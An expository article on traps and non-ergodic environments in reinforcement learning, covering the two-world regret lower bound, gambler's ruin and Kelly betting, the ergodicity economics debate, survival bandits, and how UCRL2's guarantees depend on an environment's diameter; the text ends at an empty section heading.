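# Traps, non-ergodic environments and the limits of optimal exploration

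## What a trap is, and why an unknown one cannot be reliably avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its measure of success. This works well when the agent can recover from its errors. A trap is a situation that, once entered, permanently lowers the best long-run reward the agent can obtain. An agent that starts without knowledge of its environment may have to take an action to find out what it does, and that action may lead into a trap. Computer scientists have known since at least 2000 that, for this reason, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in every environment.

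### The agent, its environment and regret

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps.

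The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A simple MDP for the robot could have the states "depot", "crowd", "customer" and "destroyed", with a 0.01 probability of moving from "crowd" to "destroyed".

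A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the direct route". That policy has the higher average reward per trip, about 89 points against 80 for the safe route, but it is much worse over a long working life. On average the robot completes 99 trips before someone destroys it, so the policy's expected lifetime total cannot exceed about 8,900 points, while the safe route earns another 80 points on every trip.

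Long-run comparisons like this one need a way to add up rewards. One way is discounting, which multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A γ closer to 1 gives the distant future more weight. For example, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now if γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 if γ = 0.99. The alternative is to add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps T without discounting.

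Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a reference policy, usually the best one, would have earned from the same initial state. If the best policy would have earned 1,000 points in 1,000 steps and the agent earned 940, its regret is 60. The theory is mainly concerned with how fast regret grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps T (sublinear regret), the average loss per step goes to zero. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. The multi-armed bandit, a row of k slot machines with unknown payouts, is learnable in this sense. Its worst-case regret is on the order of √(kT), which is about 140 for two machines and 10,000 pulls. A bad pull wastes only that pull, because the gambler can still choose the other machine afterwards.

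### Which environments can contain traps

An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves after entering it. For the delivery robot, "destroyed" is an absorbing state and also a trap, because a working robot would have kept earning reward. Other absorbing states are harmless. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state that always gives a reward of zero. A program that has escaped a maze and stopped is in such a state, and it has lost nothing because no more reward was available.

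A trap can also be a whole region of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose a robot arm pushes the object it should be handling off the table. The arm can still move through thousands of positions and return to any of them, but the object is out of reach in all of them. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies robots that learn with little human supervision. Once an agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so the paper's training method can give all of them the same constant reward, lower than any that the environment gives.

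Whether an environment can contain traps depends on which states can be reached from which others. In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. Traps are impossible there because the agent can always get back (and the expected length of the longest such journey, called the diameter, is finite). A weakly communicating MDP may also have transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy, such as the steps of a machine's one-time start-up sequence. These do no lasting harm either, because the remaining states can all be reached from one another.

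Multichain MDPs, the general case, can contain regions that an agent cannot re-enter after leaving and regions that it cannot leave after entering, as Yu and Heidt (2026) describe in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. They give the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. The best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state in communicating and weakly communicating MDPs, but it can differ between states in a multichain MDP. An agent falls into a trap when it moves to a state where that best average is lower.

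A multichain MDP need not contain a trap, however. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture of the game, but no sequence of moves can produce it from the intact wall at the start. If the designer includes that picture among the states, the MDP is no longer communicating, but the player is no worse off.

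Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact test for whether a particular action avoids traps. Let V(s, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that a steady reward of 1 has the value 1 for every discount factor. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Now let γ tend to 1, and write V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) for the limits. Action a is trap-free in state s if

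Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s),

that is, if the action preserves the best value in the long run.

Taking the limit as γ approaches 1 removes temporary losses from the comparison. Suppose an action gives the agent no reward for 50 steps and then 1 per step for ever. Its value is γ⁵⁰, which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.99, about 0.95 at γ = 0.999, and 1 in the limit, so the action is wasteful but not a trap. An action with a 1 per cent chance of permanent zero reward, and a permanent reward of 1 otherwise, has a limit of 0.99. It fails the test wherever a safe action with a limit of 1 is available. The test depends on the agent's current state. In a state where every action gives zero for ever, every action passes because none can lower the value further.

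Many papers on safety call environments without traps "ergodic", which causes some confusion because the word also has a stricter meaning. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give the strict definition, under which an MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. A communicating MDP requires only that some policy make this possible. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out this difference and notes that the ergodic condition is much more stringent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodicity" to mean "communicating", since their definition requires only that a suitable policy exist. They add that even this weaker condition fails for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much.

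Baumann and colleagues discuss a separate meaning of "ergodic", which concerns rewards. A reward process is ergodic if the average over time for one agent equals the average over many agents at one moment. The delivery robot's reward process on the direct route is not ergodic. A large fleet of new robots averages about 89 points on its first trip, but the long-run average of almost every individual robot is zero.

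### Two worlds with the same beginning

Two environments are enough for the impossibility argument. In World A, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action b leads to a permanent reward of 0. In World B, the effects are swapped. The agent has a full description of both worlds but no information about which one it is in.

Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it picks a with the same probability q in both, whatever its algorithm. In World A, it picks b with probability 1 − q and loses all T points, so its expected regret is (1 − q)T. In World B, the wrong choice is a, and the expected regret is qT. An agent that chooses correctly sees a reward of 1, which identifies the world, and can repeat the action without further loss. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one must be T/2 or more.

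| Probability q of choosing a first | Regret in World A, T = 1,000 | Regret in World B, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An early version appears in Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, published in 2000, where the first output sends the system to "heaven" or "hell" and Hutter concludes that no single system can do well in both environments. Kosoy uses a pair of worlds with swapped actions. Osband and Van Roy use a three-state MDP with a starting state, a heaven and a hell, and observe that no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 if the two possibilities are equally likely. This follows from the sum above, since the average of the two regrets is T/2 for every q. Leike's thesis concludes more generally that reinforcement learning without restrictions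 on the environment is not learnable. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* starts from the same impossibility for multichain MDPs.

Randomising helps a little, because an agent that always begins with the same action loses everything in one of the worlds, while a fair coin reduces the worst expected loss from T to T/2. No randomised strategy can do better. Any such strategy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic strategy by lot before the start, a standard argument that *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses in one of its lower bounds. Every deterministic strategy here begins with a or b, and its regrets over the two worlds sum to at least T. The expected regrets of any mixture therefore also sum to at least T, so the larger of the two is at least T/2. This average makes the outcome look somewhat better than it is, since half of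 the agents that use a fair coin lose nothing and the other half lose everything.

More computing power does not help either, because before the first action there is no evidence from which to work out which world is the real one. Hutter's example was a problem even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments with unlimited computing resources.

Running for longer does not help the agent. Regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss stays at half a point per step whether the agent runs for a hundred steps or a billion. Waiting would not help either. If the agent had a third action that gave no reward and had the same visible effect in both worlds, it could repeat that action indefinitely without gaining any evidence about which world it was in, and it would lose one point per step.

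An agent that explores at random is more likely to fall into a trap the longer it runs. In Kosoy's example, the agent stays in the good state only as long as it keeps choosing the good action, and the bad action is available at every step. If the agent acts at random on one step in a hundred, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of taking the bad action at each step, and its chance of still being in the good state after 1,000 steps is below 1 per cent. Kosoy remarks that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

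The argument requires the two worlds to be indistinguishable until the agent makes the irreversible choice. If only one world had a warning sign, and the agent could read it safely, q could differ between the worlds and the bound would fail. The result also concerns guarantees over a set of possible worlds, so it does not imply that an agent will do badly in any particular one. For example, an algorithm that always starts with action a does perfectly in World A.

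An agent can also be uncertain about its goal. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), considers an agent that must make an irreversible decision early on and cannot learn the true reward function. Turner measures regret as a proportion of the attainable value and shows that no policy can avoid losing half of that value in the worst case.

A planner can also get into this position by discarding information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that choose actions using only the average prediction of a learned world model. The paper constructs two environments with the same average prediction. Each has two routes to the goal, a short crossing and a longer detour, but the crossing carries a probability p of an irreversible outcome in only one environment. The planner receives the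 same inputs in both, so it must act the same way. If an episode lasts L time units and the crossing takes T of them, the losses in the two environments sum to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. With p = 0.1, L = 100 and T = 20, this lower bound is 4 units.

In the proof, the detour takes longer than the crossing by exactly this amount. A planner that takes the detour when the crossing is safe wastes the extra time, and one that crosses when it is dangerous wastes at least as much on average, because a failed crossing uses up the rest of the episode. But unlike the agent facing Worlds A and B, this planner can avoid the loss. Under stated conditions, it loses nothing in either environment if it does not reduce the model to its average.

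Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the two-world puzzle the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify earlier work by the assumption it makes to get round it. Most researchers assume that all errors are recoverable. They may require a communicating MDP, reset the agent periodically, or compare it with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, as asymptotic optimality does. By that last standard, an agent in Hell counts as a success, because no action there is better than any other. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a fully safe policy. The least common approach is to provide a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the agent can consult before it acts. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study agents that have no mentor but can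 abstain. This arguably belongs with prior knowledge, since the agent needs at least one option that it can rely on to do no harm. Plaut and colleagues do not claim that their own method, which uses a mentor, is immune to the Heaven or Hell problem. They argue that a mentor is a realistic assumption in high-stakes work, where recoverable errors and periodic resets often are not.

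## Gambler's ruin, Kelly betting and bandits that can go bankrupt

A gambler who runs out of money cannot place another bet. If the game was favourable, bankruptcy is a trap in the sense defined above. Mathematicians have been calculating the probability of bankruptcy since the seventeenth century, and the problem is simple enough to show how much depends on what the gambler is trying to maximise and on what it costs to learn the odds.

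### The probability of going bankrupt

Suppose a gambler starts with B units and bets one unit at a time at even money, winning each bet with probability p. Let r be the probability that the gambler's capital ever falls one unit below its present level. This probability is the same at every level, because the odds do not depend on the gambler's capital. Bankruptcy requires B such falls, so its probability is r^B.

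To find r, consider the next bet. With probability 1 − p the gambler loses it, and the fall has happened. With probability p the gambler wins, and the capital must then fall by two units, which has probability r². Therefore

r = (1 − p) + p r².

This equation has the solutions r = 1 and r = (1 − p)/p. If p is one half or less, r must be 1, since the other solution is no smaller, and bankruptcy is certain. If p is more than one half, the capital drifts upwards, ruin is no longer certain, and the second solution applies:

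P(ruin) = ((1 − p)/p)^B.

With p = 0.6, B = 5 and no upper target, the probability of ruin is (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. Roughly one gambler in eight goes bankrupt, even though each bet gains 0.2 units on average. Most of the danger comes early, because the probability of going bankrupt before reaching 10 units is already about 0.116. A gambler who has reached 20 units has only a 0.03 per cent chance of ever losing them all.

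### Why maximising expected wealth leads to ruin

If the gambler can instead choose what fraction f of current capital to stake, then at p = 0.6 and even odds each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f. This is largest at f = 1, so a gambler who wants the highest expected wealth bets everything every round. After ten rounds, expected wealth is about 6.2 times the starting capital, but only 0.6 per cent of such gamblers have any money left. Those who do have 1,024 times what they started with, and their share goes to zero as the rounds continue.

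*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, which applies gambling models to evolutionary biology, calls this the first insight of John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who proposed a different objective in 1956. Kelly's gambler maximises the rate at which capital grows over a long series of bets. If the gambler wins a share w of n bets, the starting capital grows by a factor of (1 + f)^(wn) × (1 − f)^((1−w)n). By the law of large numbers w approaches p, so the logarithm of this factor, divided by n, approaches

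g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and hence f = 2p − 1. At p = 0.6 the Kelly fraction is 20 per cent and g is about 0.020, or 2 per cent growth per round. (A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the same form returns later in algorithms by Plaut and colleagues that maximise a product of survival chances.)

| Fraction staked (p = 0.6, even odds) | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round for one gambler |
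|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Halving the Kelly stake costs only a quarter of the growth, while doubling it turns growth into slow decline.

A Kelly gambler never stakes everything unless winning is certain. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) points out that such a gambler cannot go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible and there is no borrowing. Large losses are still possible. In the paper's simulation, gamblers started with 1,000 units and made 700 successive bets, each with a 14 per cent advantage. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly gambler finished with 17,269 units, but 130 finished with no more than they started with, and the unluckiest had 18 units left. Staking half the Kelly amount reduced the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145.

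### One player and the average of many

The two growth rates differ more sharply in a well-known coin game, where heads raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. Average wealth over many players grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round. The wealth of a single player who sees equal numbers of heads and tails is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round.

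If every player starts with 100, the average wealth over all possible players is about 13,150 after 100 rounds, but a player with 50 heads has about 50 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. The game is non-ergodic in the growth sense, although it has no absorbing state, since nobody's wealth ever reaches exactly zero. The players are staking too much. For this coin, Kelly's method gives a stake of 25 per cent of wealth, at which a single player's capital grows by about 0.6 per cent per round.

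### Is the logarithm of wealth a goal?

Maximising g(f) is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth after the next bet. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in the eighteenth century as a utility function, which gives the subjective value of each amount of money. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, people should choose the option with the highest average utility, and the function can differ from person to person.

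The physicist Ole Peters thinks that using the logarithm is not a matter of taste. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters argued that Bernoulli had inadvertently replaced the average over players with the growth rate of one player over time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, claims that attending to this difference resolves many puzzles in economics. In the resulting programme, "ergodicity economics", people maximise the growth of their wealth over time, and how their wealth changes determines which function they should average. They should average wealth itself when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, and the logarithm of wealth when bets multiply it. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) adds that agents whose utility functions do not match the dynamics will end up with less wealth than those whose functions do.

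The best argument for this view is that a single player gets only one sequence of heads and tails, and so cannot collect the average over all players. A thousand people playing the coin game with separate coins could each get close to 5 per cent growth, but only by pooling their money and sharing it out again after every round.

Decades earlier, the economist Paul Samuelson had denied that people should follow Kelly's strategy just because it maximises long-run growth. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a much older paper, concedes that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him in a long enough series of bets, but he still prefers to act on his own tastes for risk. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, rejects the idea that a long horizon makes Kelly's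 strategy nearly optimal for everyone.

The case of a cautious gambler whose utility from wealth W is −1/W supports him. The expected value of 1/W after n bets is a product of n identical factors, so the same stake is best however many bets remain. At p = 0.6 that stake is about 10 per cent, and it does not approach Kelly's 20 per cent as n grows. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but replies that its supporters never claimed otherwise. The long-run benefits of Kelly betting can also take a very long time to appear. At p = 0.6, a Kelly gambler still has about an 18 per cent chance of having less than they started with after 100 bets, and *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be quite long for risky investments.

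Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, dispute Peters's claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those of decisions that a person makes only once, and requires no assumption about averages over time. They also offer a counterexample to growth as a goal. A person has $10,000 and three rounds to play. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in every round, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it divides it by 10^200,000. That rare loss gives B a much lower average growth rate than A, yet B yields $10 million with a probability above 0.999, and almost anyone would choose it. Doctor and colleagues can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds, which answers the possible objection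 that three rounds are not a long run.

The dynamics determine which strategy grows fastest, but whether a particular person should want the fastest growth depends on how long they will play, whether they need to spend money along the way and how they feel about losing most of it. The choice of what to maximise matters a great deal when ruin is possible. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth refuses any bet with even a tiny chance of total loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, while someone who maximises expected wealth accepts near-certain ruin for a large enough prize.

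Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that Peters's programme has produced few testable predictions and has no answer to ordinary problems such as how much to save for retirement. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, have since tested one prediction in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). Their 58 participants learned how abstract images changed their wealth, by fixed amounts in one session and by fixed percentages in the other, and then made 160 choices between gambles in each session. The researchers estimated each person's risk aversion on a scale where 0 corresponds to linear utility and 1 to logarithmic utility. Ergodicity economics predicts 0 for fixed amounts and 1 for fixed percentages, while expected utility theory, as the researchers interpret it, predicts the same value for both. The pre-registered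 analysis strongly favoured ergodicity economics.

An earlier experiment with 18 participants, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, had found the same shift. Doctor and colleagues criticised its analysis for treating each choice in isolation, when participants were paid only for a final outcome built from ten random rounds. The 2026 experiment updated wealth on the screen after every choice and paid in proportion to the final total. Its results are good evidence that people adapt their risk-taking to the dynamics, at least in the laboratory, but they do not answer Toda's question about saving and spending.

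### Learning the odds when watching is free

Kelly's formula requires the value of p, which a learning agent does not have. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms have a more basic problem. They maximise expected return, which leads them to the wrong stake even with unlimited data. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, on the coin game with a free choice of stake. The learned policies still lost money, though more slowly than a policy of staking everything. Algorithms that maximise long-run average reward would also stake everything, because they too take an expectation first.

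Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Beyond expected value* (2025) replaces the usual objective with a weighted sum of expected return and growth over time, which the algorithm estimates from the rewards along a single path. With all the weight on growth, the agent learns a winning strategy for the coin game. A second method learns a transformation of the returns, much as the logarithm transforms wealth in Kelly's problem, and trains the agent on changes in the transformed value. A third makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that training includes the compounding. Baumann and colleagues caution that all three have worked only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. The second method also needs a record of returns, which in the coin game can come from a run in which the agent stakes everything on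 each toss. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real investor would lose most of the money collecting the record.

With a suitable objective, a gambler can learn p without any risk of ruin, provided that the outcomes are visible whatever the stake. The information theorist Thomas Cover showed how in 1991 with the universal portfolio. In its simplest form, the gambler divides the starting capital evenly among many imaginary managers. Each manager always puts a fixed share b of the money on heads and the rest on tails, at even odds, and there is a manager for every b between 0 and 1. After n tosses with k heads, a manager's capital has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ bᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The gambler's factor is the average of this over all b:

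2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among n tosses. The best manager in hindsight has b = k/n. The expression C(n, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the gambler always has at least 1/(n + 1) of the best manager's capital. The loss in growth is at most ln(n + 1)/n per toss, which goes to zero.

In practice the gambler needs no managers. After k heads in n tosses, the gambler bets a share (k + 1)/(n + 2) of the capital on heads and the rest on tails. Before the first toss the share is one half, so the two bets cancel out. The share never reaches 0 or 1, so the gambler never loses everything. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best fixed share multiplies the capital by about 560 million, and the universal gambler's changing share multiplies it by about 22 million. Although the final amounts differ greatly, the difference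 in growth per toss is small, and the universal gambler started out knowing nothing about the coin.

### When information costs capital

The universal gambler would learn just as much by watching the coin without betting, but in many problems the agent sees the result of an action only if it takes that action. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, defined the survival bandit to study this situation. It is a multi-armed bandit in which each reward, positive or negative, is added to the agent's limited budget, and play stops for good if the budget runs out. They asked how to define regret for this problem and what strategy would be optimal.

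Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) answered much of this in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. Their main example is a trial of several medicines in which each patient's result adds to or subtracts from a running total, and the trial must stop if the total reaches a level set by an ethics committee. Early pulls are the most dangerous here because the budget is still small, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem they are the best time to explore.

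Their first result is that no policy has sublinear regret on every survival bandit. The proof is a milder version of the argument from Worlds A and B. With K arms, any policy has at least one arm that it pulls first with probability 1/K or less. Suppose that arm is the best one. The policy then probably starts with a worse arm, so a loss on the first pull is more likely. Even if it plays perfectly from the second pull on, it has a slightly higher probability of ruin than a policy that knew the best arm, and after ruin it loses all later reward.

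For example, suppose that two arms win one unit with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 and otherwise lose one, and the budget is 5. Always pulling the better arm leads to ruin with probability 0.132. Pulling the other arm once at the start raises this to 0.143. If the agent chooses its first arm by a fair coin toss, the risk rises by about 0.0055 on average. Since the better arm earns an average of 0.2 units per round, the added risk leads to an expected loss of about 1,100 units over a million rounds, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It is far smaller than the half that an agent can lose in Worlds A and B, because a single bad pull uses up only part of the budget.

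The second result is a lower bound on the probability of ruin, for arms whose rewards are −1, 0 or 1. Let wₖ and ℓₖ be the probabilities that arm k wins and loses a unit, and divide the budget B among the arms in any positive shares αₖ that add up to 1. The bound is the product, over all arms, of

min(1, (ℓₖ/wₖ)^(αₖB)).

Each factor is the gambler's ruin formula for one arm played with its own share of the budget. A policy with a lower probability of ruin than the bound for some set of arms must have a higher one for another set. Riou and colleagues also give policies, called EXPLOIT, that match the bound. They stop pulling an arm once it has lost its share, so ruin occurs only if every arm loses its share.

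The bound shows how much ignorance of the better arm raises the probability of ruin. With the same two arms and a budget of 10, an agent that knows which arm is better has a ruin probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017. An agent that splits its budget equally between the arms and keeps pulling the fair one will eventually lose that arm's whole share, so its ruin probability is (2/3)⁵, or 0.13. Not knowing which arm is better therefore raises the probability of ruin as much as losing half the budget before the start.

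Since no policy is best for every set of arms, Riou and colleagues use a Pareto criterion. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every set of arms and better on some. This requirement is weak, and it does not determine which worlds the agent should be prepared to fail in. In Worlds A and B, for example, an agent that always begins with action a is Pareto-optimal, because any agent that sometimes begins with b does worse in World A.

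EXPLOIT policies fall short of the criterion for total reward because they may permanently abandon a good arm after a few early losses. Riou and colleagues' improved algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, starts just as cautiously, but whenever its capital passes a new threshold, it sets larger loss limits and makes the abandoned arms eligible again. It is Pareto-optimal if the designer knows the number of rounds in advance and sets the thresholds accordingly. They conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal without knowing this number.

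They tested the algorithm on three arms with a budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. By the ruin formula, always pulling the arm with the highest average reward would lead to bankruptcy 13 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for the safest arm. In 200 simulations, the new algorithm went bankrupt in 4.5 per cent of runs and its simpler EXPLOIT version in 5.5 per cent, a difference of two runs. A standard algorithm that favours arms whose reward could plausibly be high went bankrupt in 10 per cent of runs. A version of Thompson sampling, which chooses arms at random according to how likely each is to be the best, went bankrupt in 30 per cent.

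The risk of ruin disappears if one arm never loses and sometimes wins, and the budget is greater than K − 1. The agent can then play each arm until it first loses a unit and drop it, which loses at most K − 1 units in total. This works even if the agent knows only that a safe arm exists and not which one it is.

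## Finite diameter: the UCRL2 and TUCRL algorithms

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent that pulls a bad arm can pull a better one at the next step. In an MDP, the agent may first have to travel back to the state where the better action is available, so the reward lost to an error depends on how long the return takes. The best-known regret guarantees for unknown MDPs assume that the agent can always return. They bound regret in terms of the diameter D, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, so the bound is infinite when D is infinite.

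### Optimism under uncertainty

An agent that always repeats the action that has worked best so far may settle on a poor one, because it never collects the data that would correct its low estimates of the others. Many algorithms avoid this through optimism. The agent considers every model of the environment that is statistically plausible given its data, picks the one with the highest achievable reward, and acts as if that model were true.

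Suppose one arm of a bandit has averaged 0.5 over 1,000 pulls, so its true mean is plausibly no higher than 0.54. A second arm has averaged 0.4 over 10 pulls, so its true mean could be as high as 0.8. The optimistic agent pulls the second arm. If that arm is as good as it could be, the agent gets more reward. If not, further pulls narrow the range of plausible means until the agent returns to the first arm. This correction fails in a trap, because the agent cannot go back after it discovers its error.

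### UCRL2 step by step

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that applies optimism to MDPs. The agent knows the number of states S and the number of actions A, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. UCRL2 works in episodes, which here are periods with a fixed policy, and the environment is not reset between them. Each episode has four steps.

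1. For each action in each state, the agent counts its past tries, N, and computes the average reward and how often each next state followed.
2. It forms a set of plausible models. At time t, a model's mean rewards must lie within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed averages. Its transition probabilities must lie within a total distance of √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N) from the observed frequencies, where the total distance is the sum of the differences over all next states.
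3. It finds the model and policy that together have the highest long-run average reward, up to a small error. For each action, the calculation moves as much probability as the set allows to the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones.
4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then a new episode begins.

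The plausible sets are very wide at first. With two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, if the agent has tried an action 95 times by step 10,000, the set still includes every possible probability distribution over next states. After 1,000 tries, the calculation can still move 31 percentage points of probability to the best next state.

The doubling rule in the fourth step keeps changes of policy rare. There are at most SA log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps, or 83 in a million steps for this small example. In the proof, each change of policy can add as much as D points to the regret, so many more changes would weaken the regret bound.

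### The regret bound and where the diameter enters

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T ln(T/δ)).

This is sublinear, since it grows roughly as √T. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D S A T),

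provided that S and A are at least 10 and that D and T are large enough. The MDP in the proof has many actions that lead from a state without reward to one that pays a full point per step. All of them rarely succeed, and one succeeds slightly more often than the rest. The agent must find it by trying, and the longer the journeys take, the more each mistaken choice costs. The two bounds differ by a factor of about √(DS), but some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

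The upper bound depends on D because of one comparison between states. Take the highest total reward that an agent could earn in a given number of steps from each state of the most favourable model. These totals cannot differ by more than D. An agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps on average and then behave as if it had started there, and it would miss at most D rewards of at most one point each. (The real environment is almost certainly among the plausible models, so journeys in the favourable model take no longer than real ones.)

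It follows that if the model's probabilities for an action are a total distance d from the true ones, its prediction is wrong by at most d × D/2. This distance shrinks in proportion to √(S/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Summing 1/√N over all T steps gives at most about 2.4 × √(SAT), and multiplying this by √S and D gives the order of the bound, D S √(AT). If D is infinite, the argument fails at the comparison between states, because an agent that can never leave the worse state may miss any number of rewards.

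### A bad state with a slow way back

A two-state example shows how the guarantee weakens. In the good state, action a earns half a point and keeps the agent there, while action b earns nothing and leads to the bad state. In the bad state, every action earns nothing and returns the agent to the good state with probability p. The return takes 1/p steps on average, so D = 1/p. The best policy always takes a, and each try of b loses (1 + 1/p)/2 points on average compared with that policy.

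| Return probability p | Diameter D | Average cost of one try of b | Steps until the UCRL2 bound falls below T (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 270 billion |
| 0 | infinite | half a point per step for ever | never |

Regret can never exceed T here, since no step can cost more than one point, so the bound gives no information until it falls below T. The waiting time grows roughly as 1/p². The constant 34 comes from a proof that covers the worst case, and UCRL2 does much better than this on such a simple problem. Even so, its plausible sets are so wide that it will try b on the order of a hundred times before giving it up. At p = 0.001 that costs about 50,000 points. (Some researchers call a costly but reversible error of this kind a "quasi-trap".)

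At p = 0 the bad state is a trap, and UCRL2 makes the agent enter it. The agent has never seen the bad state, so in the most favourable model that state gives a reward of 1 per step, and b is the quickest way there. As the agent repeats a, the plausible range for its reward narrows around 0.5. Once the top of that range is below 1, b has the higher optimistic value, and the agent takes it when it next recomputes its policy. With δ = 0.05 and a constant reward of 0.5 for a, this happens at step 257 at the latest. If the agent has only taken a until then, it recomputes its policy at steps 129 and 257, and at step 129 the range still extends to 1.

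An agent that explores at random falls into such a trap by accident, whereas an optimistic agent enters it systematically because it treats ignorance about an action as a reason to take it. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting regret bounds because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP.

### Bias span, a finer measure than the diameter

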